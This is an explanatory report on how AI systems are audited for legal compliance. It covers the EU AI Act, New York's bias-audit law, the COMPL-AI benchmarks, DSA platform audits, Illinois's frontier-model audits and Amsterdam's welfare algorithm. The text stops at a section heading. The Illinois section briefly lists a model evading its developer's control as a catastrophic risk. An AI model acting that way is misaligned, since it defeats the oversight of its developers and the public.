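Article 2 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act covers providers that sell systems in the EU, wherever they are based, and deployers located in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers elsewhere if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Suppose an American provider has never sold its CV-screening system in Europe, but a customer in New York uses it to score 500 CVs and sends the shortlist to a colleague who is filling a job in Berlin. Article 2's wording seems to cover that provider. The Act's explanatory text refers instead to output intended for use in the EU, which might exempt a provider who knew nothing about the shortlist. An auditor should therefore find out where the scores are used as well as where the software runs.

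The two EU laws can also treat the same applicant differently. Article 2 of the AI Act lists "affected persons that are located in the Union", so the woman in Singapore may have no right to an explanation under that Act when the right applies, although she has one under the GDPR.

In New York City, whether the law on automated hiring tools applies usually depends on where the job is. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) says that Local Law 144 bars employers from using such a tool in the city unless they ensure it has had a bias audit and give the required notices. According to the consultancy Buck (2023), a tool is used "in the city" if the job is at an office there at least part time, or is fully remote but associated with an office there. The law can also apply because of an employment agency's location. The law firm Gibson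 Dunn (2023) adds that the law covers screening as well as final decisions.

Someone in Munich who applies for a job at the New York office is covered by both Local Law 144 and the GDPR. Someone in Brooklyn who applies directly to the Berlin office for a job there is covered by the GDPR but not Local Law 144.

### The list for the CV screener

The table gives the main rules for the invented employer on 1 December 2026. A real list would be longer.

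| Place of the job | Binding now | Passed but not yet in force | Voluntary guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | GDPR; Germany's equal-treatment law; the works council's rights over selection guidelines, if the employer has a council; the AI Act's bans on certain practices | AI Act duties for high-risk systems (2 December 2027) | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| New York City | Local Law 144; federal, state and city discrimination laws; GDPR, because Berlin makes the decisions | Probably the same AI Act duties, because the deployer is in Germany | The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, a US standards agency |
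| Singapore | Personal Data Protection Act; GDPR, because Berlin makes the decisions | Workplace Fairness Act (expected at the end of 2027); probably the same AI Act duties | Tripartite Guidelines on Fair Employment Practices; Model AI Governance Framework |

The AI Act also leaves EU countries free to protect workers further, so an auditor in Germany cannot stop at EU law.

Singapore's Parliament passed the Workplace Fairness Act in January 2025, but the Ministry of Manpower aims to bring it into effect only at the end of 2027. Employers cannot break it until then, though it is easy to mistake for law already in force. TAFEP, the country's fair-employment body, explains in *Workplace Fairness* that once the Act takes effect, the Tripartite Guidelines will continue to cover discrimination on grounds that the Act leaves out. These guidelines are not entirely voluntary, because the ministry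 can restrict access to foreign workers for employers who ignore them.

The Act will matter to this screener because the characteristics it protects include caregiving responsibilities and language ability (McArthur, 2024, *First Workplace Fairness Bill introduced in Singapore to protect employees against discrimination*). A model that takes points off for a three-year career gap may penalise people who spent those years looking after children or parents. The employer has about a year to find out how often that happens.

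### From a duty to a test

Some duties translate directly into something an auditor can look up. Others contain a word such as "sufficiently" that somebody has to interpret first.

| Duty | Test or request | Can inspection settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Have a bias audit done before using the tool (New York) | Compare the date of the audit with the dates on which the employer scored applicants for New York jobs | Yes |
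| Publish a summary of the audit (New York) | Open the employer's website and save a dated copy | Yes |
| Give applicants meaningful information about an automated decision (GDPR) | Read 50 replies chosen at random, then change the stated reason on each CV and score it again | Partly |
| Use "sufficiently representative" training data (AI Act, from 2027) | Compare the data with each office's applicants | No |
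| Arrange for people to oversee the system (AI Act, from 2027) | Watch recruiters at work and count how often they overrule a score | No |

If an employer began scoring applicants for New York jobs on 2 March but the bias audit is dated 10 March, the employer broke the rule for eight days. Anyone can see this from the dates, without a theory of fairness.

Suppose recruiters overruled 3 of the last 1,000 scores. The scores may have been good, or the recruiters may have clicked "accept" without reading the CVs. The auditor could learn more by adding obviously wrong scores to a test queue and counting how many the recruiters catch. The Act sets no pass mark, so somebody would still have to decide whether catching 12 out of 20 is adequate oversight.

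### The case for yes-or-no rules

In their 2021 proposal, Falco and colleagues wanted yes-or-no audit rules that would settle such questions before an audit begins. The people affected would take part in an open process to draw up the rules from existing laws, guidelines and good practice. Accounting offered a precedent. When the United States introduced its general accounting principles in 1973, the financial regulator made listed companies adopt them in less than 18 months, and investors have mostly trusted audited accounts since.

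ForHumanity's *Auditing AI and Autonomous systems* makes the case at greater length. ForHumanity is a non-profit that writes audit criteria, and it had drafted more than 3,400 lines of them when it wrote this. Its executive director, Ryan Carrier, was one of Falco's co-authors, so the two arguments are not independent. The paper argues that if the rules are public and fixed, a company knows in advance what it must prove and can design its system to comply. Auditors who did not write the rules cannot bend them for a client, and companies with the same evidence get the same result. A company can also find a breach before anybody is harmed, whereas a court usually gets involved afterwards.

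The main objection is that a rule written by auditors is not the law. Only courts and regulators can settle what an open-ended legal standard means, and they may take years. The GDPR has applied since 2018, but the EU Court of Justice did not explain what "meaningful information about the logic involved" requires until the Dun & Bradstreet case in 2025. An auditor in 2020 might have used the rule "The company tells people what kinds of data it used." Dun & Bradstreet's explanation could have satisfied that rule and still fallen short of what the court later required. A rule can also be stricter than the law, so a provider that exceeds a five-point limit on mismatches in its data may still be complying with the law.

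Falco and colleagues accept part of this. The oversight boards they propose would rule on doubtful cases, and they expect courts to develop standards of care that change with the technology. For example, a court might require a "guardian driver" in the front seat of a self-driving car, then accept other precautions as the cars improve. ForHumanity seeks regulators' approval for its criteria. Approval would give the criteria more weight, though a judge could still disagree with them.

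ForHumanity also concedes that publishing clear rules inevitably shows dishonest companies how to get around them. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, for example, worked with its auditor to tailor contracts to loopholes in accounting rules.

Yes-or-no rules work best where the legal test is a plain question of fact. For an open-ended legal standard, the auditor should report the measurement alongside the verdict. If the report records that the share of women differed by four percentage points in Singapore and nine in New York, a regulator who prefers a three-point limit can apply it immediately. With only the verdict "compliant", the regulator would have to repeat the measurement.

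### COMPL-AI: from principles to benchmarks

Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) attempted this translation for language models across the whole AI Act in *COMPL-AI Framework*. The researchers, from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, started with six ethical principles in the Act's explanatory text. They grouped the Act's requirements under these principles, restated them as technical properties, and matched those to benchmarks, standard sets of test questions.

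Some of the tests closely match the legal requirements. The Act requires systems to make clear to people that they are dealing with AI, so the researchers asked each model 74 questions that it had to answer by saying it was not human. Other tests match more loosely. For discrimination, one benchmark measures whether a model's guesses about people's incomes depend on their sex, and another whether it gives similar recommendations to people from different groups. For the requirement that deployers can interpret a system's output, the researchers tested whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If it is 80% confident in each of 100 answers, about 80 should be right. That is useful to know, but it would not tell a recruiter why the model rejected somebody.

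They tested 12 models, all now old, and scored each from 0 to 1. GPT-4 Turbo came first with 0.84, which is the plain average of its scores for five principles:

(0.83 + 1.00 + 0.71 + 0.68 + 0.98) / 5 = 0.84

The sixth principle, human oversight, has no score, because the researchers found that it sets no technical requirement for a model on its own.

The perfect 1.00 is for privacy and data governance. The researchers had no access to the models' training data, so they could only check whether a model had memorised passages from certain books or certain people's details. Almost every model got nearly full marks, and the researchers concluded that these benchmarks were largely ineffective. Without the privacy principle, GPT-4 Turbo's average falls to 0.80, and that of Mistral-7B, one of the two lowest-scoring models, falls from 0.72 to 0.66. The 0.71 for transparency, by contrast, is lowered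 by a zero for watermarking, a hidden signal that marks text as machine-made, which none of the models had built in. Without the zero it would be about 0.95.

Averaging also lets a high score in one area offset a low score in another. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.98 for avoiding harmful content and 0.50 for fairness. An employer cannot make up for unlawful discrimination by using a model that avoids harmful content, so an average of 0.84 does not mean the model is 84% compliant.

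The researchers could not test some requirements. They found no adequate tool for measuring whether a language model's output can be explained, and no clear technical definition of corrigibility, which here means how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome. They also had to leave out the suitability of the training data.

Guldimann and colleagues state that their results have no legal force and that they cannot judge compliance from a score until official standards exist. They still conclude that none of the 12 models fully complied, mainly because developers had disclosed too little about their training. They published ten months before the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied, so their conclusion is better read as a warning to developers than as a finding that anyone had broken the law.

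For the CV screener, the benchmarks would test only the language model, not the cut-off score, the recruiter's screen or the employer's instructions. Swapping the names on real CVs would give much better evidence about hiring than asking the model to guess incomes.

*COMPL-AI*, the page for the current software from ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, describes a rebuilt set of tests with harder benchmarks. It says that scores from the old and new versions are not directly comparable, even on the same benchmark, so a provider that scored 0.80 on the old version and 0.70 on the new one may not have got worse. The current version has no benchmark for privacy, copyright or watermarking, and still tests interpretability only through the model's confidence.

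In April 2026, LatticeFlow AI (2026) launched AI Atlas, a public registry that links legal and industry frameworks to tests a company can run. The firm's chief executive said the registry maps "every requirement to an executable, technical evaluation", but at launch its AI Act entry covered only Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These are among the easiest of the Act's subjects to test.

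The OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026) describes a code that turns the Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models into specific measures. These measures carry more weight than a researcher's benchmark because the regulator, the EU's AI Office, led their development. But they are for companies that make these models, so an employer screening CVs cannot use them to show that it has met its own duties.

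### Duties that pull in different directions

Laws from several places often differ without conflicting. If one law requires an employer to keep records for six months and another for a year, keeping them for a year satisfies both. A third law conflicts with these if it requires the employer to delete the records before the year is up.

New York's bias audit, for example, requires figures by race or ethnicity. Because the employer makes the decisions in Berlin, the GDPR restricts how it may use that information about New York applicants. The AI Act's new permission to use sensitive data to detect bias may help if the employer meets its conditions. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists this permission among eight changes to prioritise. Alternatively, a separate New York company could run its own hiring and hold its own data, which might take the applicants outside the GDPR.

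US federal rules require most employers to keep job applications for a year. If the Berlin team sets the software to delete every rejected application after six months, which might suit German applicants, the employer will break those rules in New York.

The same feature can be lawful in one office and unlawful in another. McArthur notes that Singapore's new law makes an exception for citizenship and permanent residence. A screener that added points for Singaporean citizenship might therefore be acceptable for jobs there, but adding points for American citizenship in New York could break the city's human rights law, which protects citizenship status.

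The employer can avoid many of these problems by giving each job location its own settings. Falco and colleagues suggest something similar for machines that move around, with a local network that makes every connected system follow the local rules. In the CV screener, the location recorded for each job could determine the notice, the scoring features and the deletion date. The auditor should test remote jobs in particular, because someone may have entered "Berlin" for a job that belongs to the New York office.

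### What reopens the check

A legal check can go out of date within days. A lawyer who finished one on 23 July 2026 would have told the employer that the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems would begin ten days later. According to the law firm Cooley, the EU published the amending regulation the next day. It took effect on 27 July and delayed the duties for hiring systems by 16 months. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the Commission also issued draft guidelines that summer on which systems count as high-risk. The final guidelines are unlikely to change the status of CV screening, because the AI Act names it, but they could affect a program that only schedules interviews.

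Some findings must also be checked again when the system changes. If the provider replaces version 2.1 with version 2.2, the auditor must repeat any test that depended on scores, but need not check again whether the employer published its audit summary in March. The employer can save a lot of work by recording the facts each finding relied on. For example, the finding that the GDPR covers applicants in Singapore relies on the Berlin team making the decisions, so it would have to be checked again if the personnel department were reorganised.

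An employer that opened an office in Hanoi would have to check its CV-screening system against Vietnam's law on artificial intelligence, in force since March 2026. The law requires a conformity assessment of high-risk systems before use. An outside body must assess some of these systems, and the provider can assess the others. The employer would have to find out whether Vietnam classes CV screening as high-risk, and could not assume that an EU declaration of conformity would be enough.

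### Opinions, findings and rulings

A legal opinion is a lawyer's reasoned view of how the law applies to a set of facts, which usually come from the client. It may help an employer show that it took care, but no regulator or court has to accept it. An audit finding is evidence of whether particular facts met particular criteria. A court can use the finding, but can also decide that the auditor chose the wrong criteria.

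Official guidance carries more weight than either, because it shows how the people who enforce a law interpret it. The European Data Protection Board wrote its guidelines so that regulators across the EU would apply Article 3 consistently. A court can still disagree with those guidelines, or with New York's answers to frequently asked questions.

A regulator's decision binds the company it concerns unless a court overturns it. A court's judgment binds the parties, and when the EU Court of Justice interprets EU law, courts in every member state must follow that interpretation. These decisions do not determine what the law is in New York or Singapore.

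An auditor therefore cannot fully confirm the employer's claim that it "met every requirement". Suppose the list contains 46 duties, and inspection can settle 38 of them. The employer could instead claim that on 1 December it met those 38, and that for the other eight it followed the interpretations in a legal opinion dated 20 November. It would attach its measurements to the claim. An auditor could check all of that, and a regulator who disagreed with the opinion would know which eight findings to review.

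## What have legally required audits shown so far?

New York City has required bias audits of hiring tools since July 2023, and the largest online platforms in the EU published their first compulsory audits at the end of 2024. The platform audits found many breaches of precisely defined duties, such as late replies to people who reported illegal content. Neither law has produced much evidence about whether the hiring tools are fair or the platforms safe, partly because both let companies make choices that affect the results. From 2028, Illinois will require audits of the companies that develop the most powerful AI models, and it will also let those companies write many of the rules that auditors check them against.

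### The impact ratio

An auditor under New York's Local Law 144 has to calculate impact ratios:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance to the next stage, so the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. Dividing each rate by the higher one gives impact ratios of 1 for men and 0.8 for women. The auditor reports these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

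The women's ratio in this example is on the borderline of the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb under which US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose audit finds a ratio of 0.5 for women can publish that figure and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for New York jobs through the CV screener, and the median score is 28. Of these, 255 men (51%) and 245 women (49%) score above it, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.96. But the employer rejects everyone below 40, and only 100 men (20%) and 70 women (14%) reach that score, a ratio of 0.70. If the auditor classes the screener as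 a scoring tool, the published summary need only show the 0.96.

### What the required audit leaves out

Gerchick and colleagues collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They judged the audits inadequate for evaluating potential bias, partly because the figures often do not reflect how employers use the tools.

The law also covers only sex and race or ethnicity, not age, disability or pregnancy. The required figures do not show whether people with high scores are good at the job. The auditor examines one tool by itself, although an applicant may be assessed by several tools and people. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that an employer can exclude some of its past data, such as a particular period, if it discloses the choice. The city's rules also let the auditor decide what evidence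 to collect and how to interpret it.

The audited ratios also leave out applicants who do not state their sex or race. Suppose 80 of 400 men and 68 of 400 women pass the screener, giving women a ratio of 0.17 / 0.20 = 0.85. Another 200 applicants did not state their sex. If they were 100 men, of whom 22 passed, and 100 women, of whom 8 passed, the full pass rates would be 20.4% for men and 15.2% for women, and the ratio would fall to about 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues found that many of the audited tools could fall below four-fifths once they allowed for such missing data.

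The researchers spent hundreds of hours finding the audits. The city keeps no public collection of them, and some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. An applicant might therefore be unable to check whether a tool had become fairer since the previous year.

### 391 employers and 18 posted audits

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students act as job seekers and check 391 employers. They found that 18 employers (about 5%) had posted audit reports and 13 (about 3%) had posted notices telling applicants about a tool.

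The study does not show that the other 95% were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool is covered, and the law gives outsiders no formal way to challenge that decision. The CV screener is covered because nobody reads the CVs that score below the cut-off. Another employer could use the same model as one of three equally weighted criteria and need no audit.

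An employer with no audit on its website may therefore have no such tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law. It may still be looking for an auditor, may have posted the report where the students did not find it, or may have had an audit done and chosen not to publish the results. Some of these employers are breaking the law, but nobody outside the company can tell which. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

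Selective publication also makes the posted results hard to interpret. The study found 13 distinct reports containing 386 impact ratios, 96% of which exceeded 0.8, according to Gerchick and colleagues. Most hiring tools may treat groups fairly evenly, or employers with worse figures may have kept them private. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost much more, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 could find it cheaper not to publish. A fifth of the ratios also had missing information, mainly for Indigenous groups.

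### The Comptroller's review of enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mostly by responding to complaints. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published. Applicants who don't know that software scored their CVs are unlikely to complain about a missing audit.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit that called the department's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance where the department had found one. Because these breaches were only potential,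 they do not show how often companies broke the law, but the gap suggests that the department missed problems a second reviewer could find.

The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a Comptroller's newsletter that the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Wright and colleagues could not establish anything about those employers either. The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

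### Yearly audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines in the EU. Those with at least 45 million monthly users there, including Facebook, TikTok and Google Search, have extra duties, such as yearly audits. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to this group as a very large search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so it will need yearly audits too.

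Under Article 37, each of these companies must hire an independent auditor at least once a year to assess whether it has met its duties under the Act. The auditor rates compliance as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Any rating other than "positive" must come with recommendations, as DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) explains. These auditors must therefore judge compliance, whereas a New York auditor only has to report the ratios.

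KPMG, a consultancy that carries out some of these audits, compared the first two rounds in its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

| Opinions on individual duties | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Yet 19 of the 23 services in the 2025 round received a negative opinion overall. Both results can be true because a service can meet nearly all its duties and still fail overall. At a 6% failure rate, a service with 50 duties would fail three of them on average. A headline such as "19 of 23 platforms fail their audit" is therefore accurate but gives readers little idea of how serious the failures were.

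Comparisons between companies need similar care. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative opinion in 2024 and had the highest percentage of negative opinions in 2025. But its auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG counted that opinion once for every duty in the article, so one failure could count several times.

### How auditors handled vague duties

In 2025 auditors gave a negative opinion in 43% of reports on the duty to tell people promptly what the platform had decided about content they reported, and how to contest the decision. They did so in only 5% of reports on the duty to identify and assess "systemic risks", such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. The gap probably exists because late notices are easier to identify than poor risk assessments, not because platforms are much better at assessing risks than at sending notices on time.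 An auditor can establish that a notice was late by comparing two dates, but nobody has settled what counts as an adequate assessment of systemic risk.

Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 reports from the first round and found that most auditors had checked procedures, asking whether a platform had documented a process and linked each risk to a response. The law also requires a new risk assessment before a platform launches a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do one. Judging whether any particular launch should have had an assessment would have meant deciding what "critical" means. The auditors made no such judgment, which left the platforms to define much of the standard themselves.

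Auditors were similarly cautious in 2025. On the duty to assess risks, 45% of opinions were positive with comments, and auditors reached no conclusion in another 18% of cases. On the much simpler duty to keep the supporting documents, 87% of opinions were positive.

An auditor could still reach a firm conclusion despite the vague wording. In the first round, FTI Consulting, which audited the social network X, found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, content moderation and advertising affected systemic risks. The DSA explicitly names these factors, so FTI could treat their absence from the assessment as a breach without deciding how good an assessment has to be. X also said it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but did not produce that assessment. FTI was the only auditor in that round to give negative opinions on the risk duties.

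X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations and hired another firm, BDO, for the next audit. BDO gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, because the Commission might hold important evidence that the auditor had not seen. In this it followed guidance from an industry group whose members also include EY, Deloitte and KPMG. Concern about unseen evidence is reasonable for an auditor who will have to defend an opinion later. But as Albert argues, withholding conclusions removes the outside check where there is most reason to want one, and an investigation can last for years.

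Audit results have also been inconsistent. According to KPMG, X's auditor gave no negative opinion on any individual duty in 2025 but gave a negative opinion overall because of the number of investigations. Facebook's and Instagram's auditors cited the same reason for giving no overall opinion.

The third round was still coming out in early December 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that the auditor FTI again found the pornography site Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors, after the company again refused to verify ages across the whole site. Pornhub argued that age checks would push people towards less safe sites. FTI rejected that argument two years running, but an audit opinion alone cannot force a company to change, and the site still has no such checks.

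### How auditors tested recommender algorithms

A recommender algorithm chooses which videos or posts to show each user. The DSA requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling (using personal data to predict a person's interests). *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how auditors checked this and related duties in the 2024 reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

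In its audit of YouTube, EY compared the recommendations before and after changing the settings. EY also audited Facebook and Instagram, but there it reported checking that users could find and change the setting, which does not establish that the algorithm behaves differently afterward. KPMG, which audited TikTok, reported that it could not get enough evidence about all the changes to the algorithm during the year to say whether the settings had worked throughout.

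TikTok received a worse result than the others on this duty, although its auditor had been the most open about what it could not establish. EY reported that it had "validated with reasonable accuracy" YouTube's method of telling children from adults, but published no error rate. In its audit of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, EY treated the age that users gave as reasonably certain, so it would not have detected a twelve-year-old who claimed to be 20.

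Solarova and colleagues saw only the public versions of the reports. The auditors may have done more work than those versions describe, but a reader who has to rely on the public version cannot assume that they did.

The auditors followed the IAASB's general assurance standard, ISAE 3000, and used methods from financial audit, such as reading records, interviewing managers and repeating a procedure. These methods work well for controls that keep working until somebody changes them. Recommender algorithms keep retraining on new data, so a test may be out of date within a month. Auditors also cannot rely on the platform's own explanations. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

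They propose that auditors simulate users instead. For example, an auditor could create 40 accounts, have half watch football and half watch cookery, then switch them all to the version without profiling. If the football accounts still received far more football than the others, the platform would be using their history despite the setting. The auditor could repeat the test every week at little extra cost.

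The share of negative audit opinions on recommender duties fell from between 13% and 25% in 2024, depending on the duty, to zero in 2025, which KPMG describes as a marked improvement. Platforms published better descriptions of their algorithms, but many still gave too little detail about how much weight each factor carried. No platform's internal controls were good enough for an auditor to rely on them without further tests.

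### What Illinois will ask an auditor to establish

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The law firm Cooley describes the change as a move beyond relying on documents that developers write about themselves (*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audits become compulsory on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. A company qualifies if it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year, so the provider of the CV screener would fall far short of qualifying.

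A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Examples include a model giving expert help with biological weapons or evading its developer's control.

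The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the Act that contains these duties, describe any material departures from it, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. That assessment includes whether the developer has put senior people with real authority in charge of the work. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

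Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, but the compulsory audit does not have to cover this duty because it is in another section of the law. The auditor will see the incident response process described in a company's framework, but does not have to check that every report reached the state on time, even though the auditor could do this by comparing dates.

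Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

### A company's own framework or an outside standard

The Illinois Act lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, but the developer decides most of what it promises about each. For example, the developer defines its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Auditors therefore largely check whether the developer did what it promised.

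An audit that checks only whether a developer kept its own promises can miss how dangerous its model is, as two hypothetical companies illustrate. The first promises not to release a model without extra safeguards if it answers more than 20% of a set of hard questions about making biological weapons. Its model answers 25%, and the company releases it without them. The second company sets its threshold at 60% and releases a model that answers 50% of the same questions, also without extra safeguards. The auditor must report a breach only by the first company, although the second company's model answered twice as many questions.

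The first company could also have raised its threshold to 30%, because the Act allows a developer to modify its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If a company writes "we will consider further tests where appropriate", its commitment may be too vague for an auditor to ever find a breach.

There is still a good case for this kind of audit. There is no agreed score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, and a number written into law in 2026 might be useless by 2028. A developer can fit its framework to its own models and revise it as they change. Publishing the framework also lets outsiders hold the company to it. Without an audit, the public would have had only the first company's word that it had respected its 20% threshold.

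An outside standard is useful because a company that chooses its own audit criteria has an interest in picking ones it can meet. If both developers had to meet the same 20% threshold, both would fail, and a buyer could compare them. The DSA audits suggest that even a law may not provide a usable outside standard if its wording is too loose, though guidance can help. Scott and Jahangir found that after the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, most platforms compared their protections with those guidelines in the 2026 round. This gives their auditors a common point of reference.

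But a precise external standard can measure the wrong thing. Every employer calculates New York's impact ratio the same way, and can do so correctly without learning whether its cut-off score excludes women.

For the most powerful models, it would be better for auditors to check both that a company followed its own framework and that the framework met a minimum standard set by someone else. An earlier version of California's SB 813, described in a California State Assembly analysis, came close to this. It would have created a state commission to publish minimum standards, based on California's existing legal requirements, and more demanding safety standards for companies that wanted to go further.

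The version that became law in September 2026 sets up a voluntary scheme. The state's Government Operations Agency will set requirements, including on expertise and methods, for the "independent verification organizations" that will assess AI systems and models, according to a press release from the California State Senate. A developer that never asks for an assessment breaks no rule, so the public will be able to infer as little from a missing assessment as from a missing bias audit in New York.

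Federal minimum standards may arrive sooner. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump (law firm Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, November 2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

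The companies will therefore have to choose their auditors a month before they know the standards. An auditor who starts work in early January will have little to use except each company's own policies. Standards for internal controls may also leave open the hardest question, which is what counts as too dangerous to release. For example, they could require a senior safety officer to approve every release. An auditor could then confirm that the officer signed all twelve of last year's approvals, but without a definition of "too dangerous" the auditor would have no standard for judging whether the officer was right to sign them.

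## What happened when Amsterdam tried all three kinds of check?

Between 2019 and 2023 the city of Amsterdam built Smart Check, a model that scored applications for welfare benefits and selected which ones staff should investigate. The city tested the model for bias, chose a type of model people could read, and put the project through legal and outside reviews. It then tried Smart Check on real applications and stopped the project after seeing the results.

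The fullest account comes from a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The main story is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and the calculations are in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city gave the journalists the model and its documentation. Data-protection law barred it from sharing applicants' records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and sent back totals. The journalists saw no sign that anyone had altered the figures, though the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

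### The aim, the data and the model

When somebody in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit her home. More than half of investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening, so that fewer people would be investigated and a larger share of investigations would find a real error.

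According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the model was mainly meant to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much assistance has to pay back the excess. The city projected that it would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. Officials also knew the harm a bad system could do. An algorithm had contributed to a national scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud, and the Dutch government resigned over it in 2021.

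The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. More than half of the records were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only around 7% of welfare recipients. The data had the selective labels problem because it covered only people whom somebody had already chosen to investigate. The city also admitted that the labels depended on subjective judgement.

Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that works out how much each feature adds to or subtracts from a score, then sums these amounts. A reader can therefore see, for example, how much an applicant's assets raised her score. The model used 15 features, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of registered addresses. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. A score above 0.56 sent the application for investigation.

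### Choosing a measure of fairness

The city compared how the model treated different groups, and the results depended on the measure used. These are the figures for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were flagged wrongly (false discovery rate) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Share of all applicants flagged wrongly (false positive share) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
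| Share of applicants not worth investigating who were flagged anyway (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model disadvantaged people without Dutch nationality on three of the measures, but its false discovery rate was higher for Dutch people, meaning that flags against them were more often wrong.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share, so that the same share of each group would be investigated needlessly. It thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency.

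The drawback of that choice is that equalizing wrongful flags can widen the gap in the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong. Of every 100 non-Dutch applicants, the first model flagged about 35 correctly and 18 wrongly, compared with 21 and 14 of every 100 Dutch applicants. If the city had cut the wrongful flags against non-Dutch applicants to 14 and changed nothing else, the burden would have been equal, but 29% of flags against non-Dutch applicants would have been wrong (14 of 49), compared with 40% of those against Dutch applicants (14 of 35). The gap would have grown from about 6 points to 11.

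Lighthouse Reports found that this gap did grow substantially when the city corrected the model. A more accurate model can sometimes narrow several gaps together, so Lighthouse slightly overstates the problem when it argues that narrowing one gap always widens another. But an imperfect model can't be equal on every measure at once when the groups differ in how often their applications really need investigating.

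### Correcting the first model

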